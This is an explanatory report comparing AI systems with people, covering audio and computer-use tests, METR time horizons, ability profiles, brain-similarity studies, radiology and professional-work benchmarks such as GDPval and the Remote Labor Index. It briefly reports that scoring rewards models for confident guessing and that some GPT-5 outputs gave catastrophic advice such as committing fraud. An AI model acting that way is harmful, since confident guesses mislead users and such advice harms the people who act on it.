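The evidence for a human lead is weaker here than for hearing, because the human figure is a completion time, not a success rate. Competent office workers would presumably finish far more than a fifth of such tasks. But the result is from August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, and a stronger model may have narrowed the gap. Scores also depend on the tools allowed. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* can type commands directly to the computer, while most official comparison systems can only use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would.

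### Hearing

Jin and colleagues built a test of 5,306 recordings and questions covering 32 skills, and gave it to 26 models that can process sound. They then divided 20 questions on each skill among 24 people, with two to five answering each question. Another AI model judged whether the models' answers matched the official ones, so correct answers in unexpected words would still count.

Six models scored higher than the people overall, which put people in seventh place. People's rankings on the five main abilities were very uneven:

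| Ability | People's rank |
|---|---|
| Auditory processing, such as telling similar sounds apart | 1st |
| Processing efficiency | 1st |
| Knowledge prompted by sound | 7th |
| Memory for what was heard | 13th |
| Reasoning about sounds | 18th |

The first place in auditory processing means more than the one in efficiency, because the researchers measured a model's efficiency by how many reasoning tokens it used to reach a correct answer, and people don't produce tokens when they think.

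The models did much better on auditory tasks when they could use words or general knowledge of speech, with median scores of 56% to 74%. Their median scores were 31% to 42% on distinguishing speech sounds, naming a pitch and following a rhythm. The typical model did worst at locating the source of a sound, with a median of 28%, and the best model reached only 46%. Models were also close to guessing when identifying a machine from its noise, which a mechanic may do without thinking.

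The human figures for single skills are rough because they come from only 24 people and 20 questions per skill. If people got half of 20 questions right, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Combining the seven auditory skills gives 140 questions and a smaller margin, so the overall lead in auditory processing is more believable than a lead on any one skill.

### How a time horizon is calculated

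Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, so METR converts success rates into lengths of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The chance falls as tasks get longer.
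4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The time horizon is measured by how long a task takes a person. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may spend only a few minutes on a 16-hour task, and it may still fail.

In a simple version of such a curve, with *h* as the 50% horizon and *t* as the time a person needs,

chance of success = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*).

With *h* at 16 hours, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task. Its chance of success reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about ten minutes. This drop in reliability on longer tasks is why METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Margondai and colleagues also put the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% one. Saying that AI "can do 16-hour tasks" is therefore accurate only if failing half the time is acceptable.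 Toby Ord's model gives somewhat longer times for the same agent but leads to the same conclusion.

Estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's current test includes too few tasks that long. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Suppose an estimate relied on only five tasks, each of which takes people about 24 hours. The formula would give a horizon of 16 hours if the agent completed two of them and 36 hours if it completed three, so luck on a single attempt could change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

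The choice of tasks also matters at shorter lengths. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, the values changed somewhat, although most stayed within the old estimates' margins of error.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of work on which METR measured it. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took a person 1.6 hours, Qwen-CUA-Max's strict score would correspond to a horizon of about 26 minutes. The leading models have horizons of 16 hours or more on software. The comparison isn't fair, because the models are different, but it shows how misleading it would be to apply a software horizon to office work in general.

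### Profiles of many abilities

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's strengths and weaknesses together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Bengio and Marcus, who disagree about much else, both contributed. The paper's ten abilities, each worth ten points, come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

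| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could keep new knowledge from one session to the next, which is the problem of continual learning. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts.

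The totals depend on human judgement and may differ between graders. The team described tasks and gave examples, but left graders to decide, using the best tests available, whether a model could do each task. The team defined a score of 100% as mastery of everything on the list, including calculus and art history, rather than as the average of any group of people. Many well-educated adults would not reach it, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical person's ability.

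The list also leaves out much of what people do best. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities, and notes that the team excluded six physical or sensory ones. Smell, touch and movement are among the abilities missing from the ten, so being able to load a dishwasher would not raise the score.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used statistics to estimate AI systems' abilities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues relied on graders. They collected 19,535 questions from existing tests, and two AI models rated how much of each ability a question required, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged others that usually occurred together, which left eight. They then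 calculated the ability levels that would best explain each of six AI systems' right and wrong answers. For example, a system that usually fails questions that require a lot of planning gets a low level for planning.

All six systems had similar profiles. On average, they were strongest in semantic memory (general knowledge of facts), followed by social understanding and language. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects and, above all, object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others at planning, so weakness in that area is less general than the average suggests. The six included several small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and none of the leading models of late 2026.

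The low score for object permanence needs careful interpretation because levels for different abilities are not meant to be equivalent. The method is better at comparing two systems on the same ability than at ranking one system's abilities. The systems answered 46% of the questions involving object permanence correctly, compared with 59% for semantic memory, a clear difference but a smaller one than the estimated levels (0.3 and 5.6 on a logarithmic scale) seem to imply. No group of people answered the questions, so the profiles show where these systems were relatively weak but not how far they were behind people.

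Models are strong in knowledge and language across the studies. Their memory results differ because the two tests measured different kinds of memory. The audio test measured whether models could remember something from earlier in a recording, and this was among their better abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models would still know something the next day, and the models scored zero.

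### Why the profile is uneven

Researchers often call such an uneven profile "jagged". It is partly explained by what the models learned from. Text contains a lot about history and contract law, but little about how to recognize a failing bearing by its sound. The audio results fit this explanation well, since the same models did better when words could help.

Another part is how easily a computer can check an answer. A program can tell whether a sum is right or a piece of code works, so developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of such problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. That would explain why GPT-5 scored six points higher than GPT-4 in mathematics and seven points higher in reasoning, but no higher in storing memories. But Jin and colleagues found that some models whose language component had extra training in mathematics still did poorly when the numbers came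 from sounds.

Checking answers can also encourage models to guess. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. According to research cited by Margondai and colleagues, current training and testing reward confident guesses in this way. Checking can also give a model too little information to improve. A program can check the final state of an OSWorld task, but if the model fails after 200 steps, a result of "wrong" gives it little information about which step to change.

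The choice of tests exaggerates the unevenness. When models pass 90% on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one. ARC-AGI-2 was designed around puzzles that people could solve and machines couldn't, and the leading models scored under 5% when it appeared in 2025. Just over a year later, that gap had closed. A list of human advantages will always include many from tests recently built to defeat current models, and some of those advantages won't last.

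Tests designed for people have the opposite bias. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers look for abilities that distinguish one candidate from another and take for granted those that every adult has, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. If language models were the standard, people would look just as uneven, with excellent hearing but almost no knowledge of specialist subjects such as Portuguese tax law.

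Performance can also be uneven within one skill. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all possible tasks along a line, with the model knowing the right answers only at scattered points. Between two known points it has to estimate. Its expected squared error at any point is

(distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) ÷ length of the gap.

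In the middle of a gap 2 units long, this is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. In the middle of a gap 8 units long, it is 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2.

If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5. But a task chosen at random is four times as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one, so the average gap that a user encounters is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8.

In Gans's model, users therefore meet an AI's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest. Doubling the number of known points would halve every gap, but 80% of tasks would still fall in the longer gaps. The model is a theory without test data, and real tasks don't lie along a line, but it could explain why a much better AI can still surprise its users with a basic mistake.

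### Whether one overall score means anything

An overall score depends on how much each ability counts. Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten equal weight but acknowledged that other weightings would be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics made up 60% of the total, and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three made up only 10%, it would score 46%.

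An overall score also depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. In an ordinary average, it can. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Neither method is right for every purpose. A system that can't store memories may be excellent for translating a letter but useless for managing a patient's care over a year. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

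The same problem affects people's seventh place overall in the audio study. They were best at perceiving sounds but 18th at reasoning about them, so their overall rank is a poor guide to how well they do either.

An overall score for an AI system makes more sense when each ability is weighted by its importance to a particular job. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. Planning, general knowledge, working memory and language were important in almost every activity, while warehouse staff rated finding their way around a space as more important than others did. The same AI system can therefore score differently for each job, and weak spatial reasoning would lower its score more for warehouse work than for office work.

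## Comparing what happens inside: brain recordings and network activity

Test scores show what people and machines can do, but not whether they do it in the same way. To find out, researchers record activity in brains and networks as both process the same sentences or pictures.

### How researchers score similarity

Most of the brain recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures each one every second or two. In some hospital patients, researchers can record from electrodes on the brain's surface instead. Recording from a network is much easier, because a program can save the value of every unit.

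In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used a common method. They gave a network the same sentences that people had read or heard. For each voxel, they found the weighted sum of the network's units that best matched the voxel's responses to some of the sentences, then used those weights to predict the voxel's responses to the rest.

Suppose a network has only two units, A and B. For one sentence, A is 1, B is 0 and the voxel's response is 2. For another, A is 0, B is 1 and the response is 1. The weights that fit are 2 for A and 1 for B. For four held-back sentences, they might give these predictions:

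| A | B | Predicted response (2A + B) | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is low, but no model could reach 1, because the recordings contain noise. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by measuring how well other people's recordings predict one person's. In one of Schrimpf and colleagues' three sets of recordings, the ceiling was 0.32. With that ceiling, the network would score 0.2 ÷ 0.32, or about 63%. The final "brain score" is an average over many voxels and people, using the network's best-performing layer.

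A brain score of 100% here corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for only about 10% (0.32²) of the variation in the recordings. The rest counts as noise, including anything peculiar to one reader, such as a memory that a sentence brings back.

### Near-perfect scores in 2021

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models. The largest version of GPT-2 scored close to 100% on two sets of brain recordings and 32% on the third. Earlier kinds of models had typically reached at most 30% to 50%.

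Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained networks with random weights scored well above chance, which suggested that their design was already somewhat brain-like.

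### Most of the match had simpler explanations

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. One member of the team, Idan Blank, had also worked on the 2021 study.

Hadidi and colleagues found a problem in how the earlier team had chosen the held-back sentences. The team had picked them at random, so the model often trained on the sentences just before and after a held-back one. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so recordings made close together look alike. A model can use this similarity to predict the held-back recordings without processing any language. To show this, Hadidi and colleagues built a program that treated neighbouring sentences as similar and had no information about their words. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 did, or better.

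When the researchers held back whole passages or stories, the program's score fell to zero. GPT-2's score also fell, but stayed well above the program's. Most of what remained also had simple explanations. In the largest set of recordings, three things accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 could explain: a sentence's position in its passage, the number of words, and a fixed list of word meanings that ignores context. Adding GPT-2 to these improved the predictions significantly in only about 3.4% of voxels. Position and the number of words alone explained almost everything the untrained network had seemed to get right.

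The relationship with next-word prediction also disappeared when the researchers excluded the simplest models, which cannot use context. This removes the main support the 2021 study offered for its claim about prediction in the brain.

Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings, which come from groups of five to ten people. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found the same flaw in only one. Studies with longer stories and more data often still find that better next-word predictors match the brain better. Position may also reflect real language processing, since readers build up meaning as they move through a sentence.

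Other evidence suggests that some of the similarity is real. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared similarly designed networks trained on text and on protein sequences. The protein networks scored at most 0.03, while the weakest text-trained network scored 0.23, so training on language matters. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to produce sentences that would raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the intended effect, which a model that had only picked up slow drift in old recordings could not have achieved.

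Even a real match would not show that the brain learns by predicting words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers the alternative explanation that prediction forces a network to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. A network predicting text and a person following a conversation both have to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank, so they can share such features even if their goals differ.

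### Similarity levels off as language models improve

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, compared models of different sizes using recordings from nine people who listened to stories. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with up to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did clearly worse. They also compressed the models, for example by storing each weight less precisely. This made the models worse at handling grammar and how sentences connect, but most compression methods hardly changed how well the models predicted brain activity.

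One explanation is that the recordings mainly reflect basic language skills, which models acquire early. AlKhamissi (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, concludes that a model's fit to the brain's language areas depends more on its command of linguistic rules and patterns than on its ability to use language in the world. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports this. As a model trains, it begins to predict activity better on the left side of the brain, where most language processing takes place, than on the right. This difference follows the model's progress in grammar more closely than its progress in understanding. If other parts of the brain do much of the reasoning, a model can become much better at reasoning without resembling the language areas more closely.

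Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, found a closer connection between a model's similarity to the brain and its language ability. They gave small language models further training that preserved their ability to predict text but made their internal activity as useless as possible for predicting brain recordings. Comparison models got the same training with the recordings in scrambled order. On more than 200 sets of language tests, the less brain-like models generally did worse than the comparison models, especially on meaning and grammar. The results for GPT-2 were weaker and not always consistent.

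This shows that brains and language models need some of the same information, but it probably doesn't show that a more brain-like model is always better. Recordings of someone reading reflect the words and their meanings, so training that removes whatever predicts those recordings is likely to remove information about words and meanings too.

### Better vision with less similarity

Among image networks, higher accuracy has begun to go with less similarity to the brain. Soon after the breakthrough of 2012, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in the same task. For some years, more accurate networks also predicted those neurons' responses better.

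*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend has reversed. Among the networks that best matched monkeys' neurons, the fit improved until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70%, when the networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched the neurons less well.

The researchers found the same pattern in a second set of monkey recordings. For this test, they scored hundreds of networks on the version of ImageNet that counts every correct label. People had mostly beaten the best network of 2020 on that version, but 111 of the networks in this test were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

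A third comparison suggests a reason. People marked the parts of each picture they thought were most useful for recognising the object, and the researchers calculated which parts had most influenced the networks. The best match, which accounted for about half the variation in the human markings, came from a moderately accurate network. More accurate networks relied increasingly on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. A watermark can be a good clue in a collection of internet photographs, but it wouldn't help a monkey recognise real objects.

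When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts of images that people had marked, the networks became more brain-like and also matched monkeys' neurons better. The divergence therefore seems to result from how developers train networks, not from a limit on how brain-like an artificial network can be.

### Larger models are worse at predicting how people read

Language models show a similar reversal in how well they predict reading speed. People slow down at words they don't expect. A model's version of this is surprisal, calculated from the probability *p* that it gave the word:

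surprisal = −log₂ *p*.

A word with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of one in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If the model's predictions match people's expectations, its surprisal should be high where people slow down.

Earlier studies, including Schrimpf and colleagues', had found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion weights. They tested the models on reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and both groups of readers, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse. The trend was statistically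 significant in five of the six comparisons.

The larger models went wrong particularly on names, and also on nouns and adjectives in general. Suppose an editorial mentions a minor politician. A large model trained on many articles about her might give her surname a probability of one in four, while a typical reader would give it one in 64. The reader would slow down at the name, but the model's low surprisal would not predict the slowdown.

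A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), found that the amount of training text was mainly responsible. Most models predicted human reading times best after training on about two billion tokens. With more training, they got better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times. Two billion tokens is roughly 20 times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard, but only a tiny part of what a large model trains on.

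### Sutskever and Hassabis on the same panel

At the MIT panel in October 2023, Sutskever and Hassabis gave different impressions of how closely AI resembles the brain. According to the CBMM transcript, Sutskever spoke of "mounting evidence" that networks and brains represent pictures and language in more similar ways than one might expect. He thought studying networks would quite likely teach researchers more about the brain, though he also said it would be amazing "if it turned out to be true". Hassabis said the leading systems were "increasingly diverging from maybe how the brain works".

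Sutskever and Hassabis may both have been right, because they were talking about different things. Sutskever meant the patterns of activity a network learns, while Hassabis was describing systems that drew more and more on engineering and less on neuroscience. Two systems can be built very differently and still learn to represent a cat in similar ways.

Later evidence has weakened Sutskever's claim without refuting it. Hadidi and colleagues' recheck removed much of the best-known evidence in language, but the experiments with protein sequences and specially written sentences suggest some real similarity. In vision, his claim holds well for networks of moderate accuracy. The findings on monkeys' neurons and reading times fit Hassabis's word "increasingly", although they concern activity and behaviour, while he was talking mainly about engineering.

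The trend varies by measure, however. Hinton, who had come to doubt that brain-likeness helps AI, pointed out at the panel that the 2012 image network relied heavily on texture, and that newer generative models rely on it much less when they classify pictures. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so some newer networks have become more like people in this respect.

### Similar answers by different means

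Some differences show up in behaviour, without any brain recordings. The linguist Shalom Lappin gives several examples in a 2026 review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. One concerns sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", in which "holds" has to agree with "man", not the nearer "cabinet" or the earlier "keys". Lampinen tested a language model with 70 billion weights on sentences with this kind of nested structure. After seeing two examples, the model did better than people on almost all the sentences.

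People find such sentences harder as more words separate the subject from its verb, because they have to remember the subject. A language model has direct access to every earlier word in the passage, so its better score comes partly from better memory and does not show that it knows more grammar.

In another study, Jang and colleagues asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sounded. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. But when a picture came before the sentence, the models rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower, while people's ratings hardly changed. The correlation alone doesn't show this difference. Jang and colleagues think people can easily ignore a picture when judging a sentence, while a model includes it in the calculation.

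### Why similarity and ability can come apart

Comparisons of internal activity can also make different systems look alike. A popular alternative to brain scores measures whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses simulations to show that systems can get high scores even if they classify objects in quite different ways. For example, in a set of photographs where every bird has sky behind it and every fish has water, a system that recognises shapes and one that uses only backgrounds would both separate the birds from the fish. But the second system would group a photograph of a duck on a pond with the fish.

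Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how well such comparisons identify the right model. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial answers from one model at a time and checked whether the usual method would identify that model as the source. The best-fitting model was sometimes the wrong one, even though the source was among the candidates. No candidate network is an exact copy of a brain, so the method is likely to be even less reliable with real people.

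A stricter test covers several brain regions at once. Each region's activity resembles that of some regions more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that even vision models at the top of the usual rankings often fail to reproduce it. Two models can match a single region equally well and still differ sharply on this test.

Even a perfect similarity score would not prove equal ability. Two chess players could picture a position in the same way and choose different moves, because playing well also depends on how they use that picture. In Oota and colleagues' study, models with 3 billion and 14 billion weights had equal brain scores, although larger models generally perform better.

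A network can perform as well as a person even when its activity bears little resemblance to the brain's. A pocket calculator and a person multiply in different ways and get the same answer. The four image networks that beat people on ImageNet matched the activity of monkeys' neurons less closely than many weaker networks did.

Brain scores are also poor evidence about whether people or machines learn better, because they come from networks that have finished training. They would be more informative if researchers compared how much training each network needed to reach a given score. Hosseini and colleagues reported high scores for models trained on about as much language as a child hears. But Hadidi and colleagues found that this study was among those that chose their held-back sentences at random, so its scores need checking too.

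## Evidence from real work and the physical world

Most tests measure one task, but a job combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. A machine can therefore beat professionals on a test and still leave them most of their work. Radiology is the best-known example, partly because of a forecast by Hinton.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016, Hinton advised that people stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten, and ten years have now passed.

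Programs have learned to read some kinds of medical image as well as specialists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia slightly better than four radiologists did on average. The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence, because it took place in ordinary breast-cancer screening and involved almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. For a randomly chosen half of the women, a program first estimated the risk of cancer, and most scans then went to one radiologist instead of two. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists working with the program found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The trial tested radiologists and the program together, so it doesn't show how well the program would do alone.

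Demand for radiologists still grew. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average pay was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

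Mousa's explanation includes both weaknesses in the programs and obstacles outside them. Programs that do well on tests often do worse in hospitals, where the scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let a program make a diagnosis without a doctor. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their time reading images. They talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach, so even a program that read images perfectly would not do most of their job. Cheaper readings might also lead doctors to order more scans.

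### Two tests built from paid work

Two tests from 2025 were designed to resemble whole jobs more closely. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's *GDPval* by asking professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. In one task, an account manager at a medical-equipment company has to prepare a quotation from a price list. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

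In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on complete projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

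| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 from 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Typical product | Report, spreadsheet or slides | 3D model, video, design or audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the original 2025 study | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Leading score in 2026 | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 (April) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 (July) |

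The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both tests show rapid progress, but the same model matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test and only 6% in the other.

Both scores are less precise than they look. OpenAI designed GDPval and reports its own models' results on it, and its figure counts ties as well as wins. An earlier model, GPT-5.2, scored 71% at one setting, but 21 points of that were ties, so graders preferred its work only half the time. The graders agreed with one another in 71% of comparisons. They may sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, since Grok's work occasionally included its name.

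The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but that is less impressive than it sounds when almost everything fails. If two people each accepted a random 3% of projects, they would agree on

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of them. The sample is also fairly small. Fable 5's 15.8% amounts to 38 projects, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way.

The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% since 2025 came partly from better models and partly from giving the agents more resources. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project and, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a limit of one hour. In the July tests, the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it.

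### Why one model scores 85% and 6%

The kind of product seems to matter most. GDPval's tasks usually end in text or an office file, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can view or hear on a web page, so it contains a lot of design, animation and architecture. In 2025, the agents' few successes included logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. Their failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

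The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer, so the projects' length does not seem to explain the results. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. On GDPval, whose tasks take professionals a quarter as long on average, models did worse on longer tasks. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which works well for software but not for the Remote Labor Index's mixture of work.

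Models may also lack suitable tools. Brand and Burnham point out that some of the programs freelancers use, such as Photoshop, don't run on the Linux computers the agents had, so the agents had to use substitutes. A professional forced to switch programs would also do worse, at least at first.

AI systems are also weak at checking visual work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen, as anyone who opened the model would notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched theirs. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did, although it still ranked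 the models in nearly the right order.

The result is a reason for caution about other tests that use AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on a version of GDPval that compares models with one another. Brand and Burnham say an earlier version used an AI judge. Such a ranking is useful for choosing a model but is much weaker evidence of how close the model's work comes to a professional's.

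Other tests of professional work give results between the two extremes. APEX-Agents sets tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, and deliberately fills the computer with irrelevant files. In February 2026, the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks with checkable results, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be luck.

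All these tests are still simpler than a real job. On both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets one complete set of instructions and delivers its work once. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication or unwritten knowledge. When the GDPval team cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. It had trouble working out what the task required, which employees often have to do first.

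### How much time a good score saves

A model that usually does good work can still save little time if someone has to check everything. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time for an expert who has a model try a task, reviews the result and does the task over if it isn't good enough:

time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time for review, *w* is the chance that the work is good enough and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a *w* of 39%, which gives

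4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 12% faster. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down.

If *w* rose to 85%, about GPT-5.5's score with ties included, and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 174 minutes. The expert would be 2.3 times as fast and would spend more than 60% of that time on review. Even a perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, unless the expert could check less or faster. Experience with a model should shorten the review, so these figures may be too pessimistic.

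These estimates may also be too optimistic, because the formula leaves out the cost of errors that go unnoticed. Other experts reviewed the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional and rated about 3% of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. One such mistake could cost more than the savings from hundreds of successful tasks.

### What happened to programmers

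The best evidence on this question comes from programming, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. The results also depend heavily on what researchers measure.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on large public software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

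Because the tasks were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence about the effect of giving these developers the AI tools of early 2025. It compared developers working with and without AI, so it gives little evidence of what the tools could have done alone. Someone who didn't know the software might have gained more from the same tools. The developers' mistaken impression also weakens the evidence from the many surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

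METR's follow-up, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), found signs of improvement. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both margins of error included the possibility of no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because some developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the developers and tasks that gained most, so the trial may have underestimated the benefit.

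Studies of companies and software markets measure output instead of time. He and colleagues (2026) studied a firm where the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, doubled. The increase is evidence of more activity by people and AI together, but it doesn't show how much more useful software the firm produced, because a developer can split one change into several requests and others still have to review each one.

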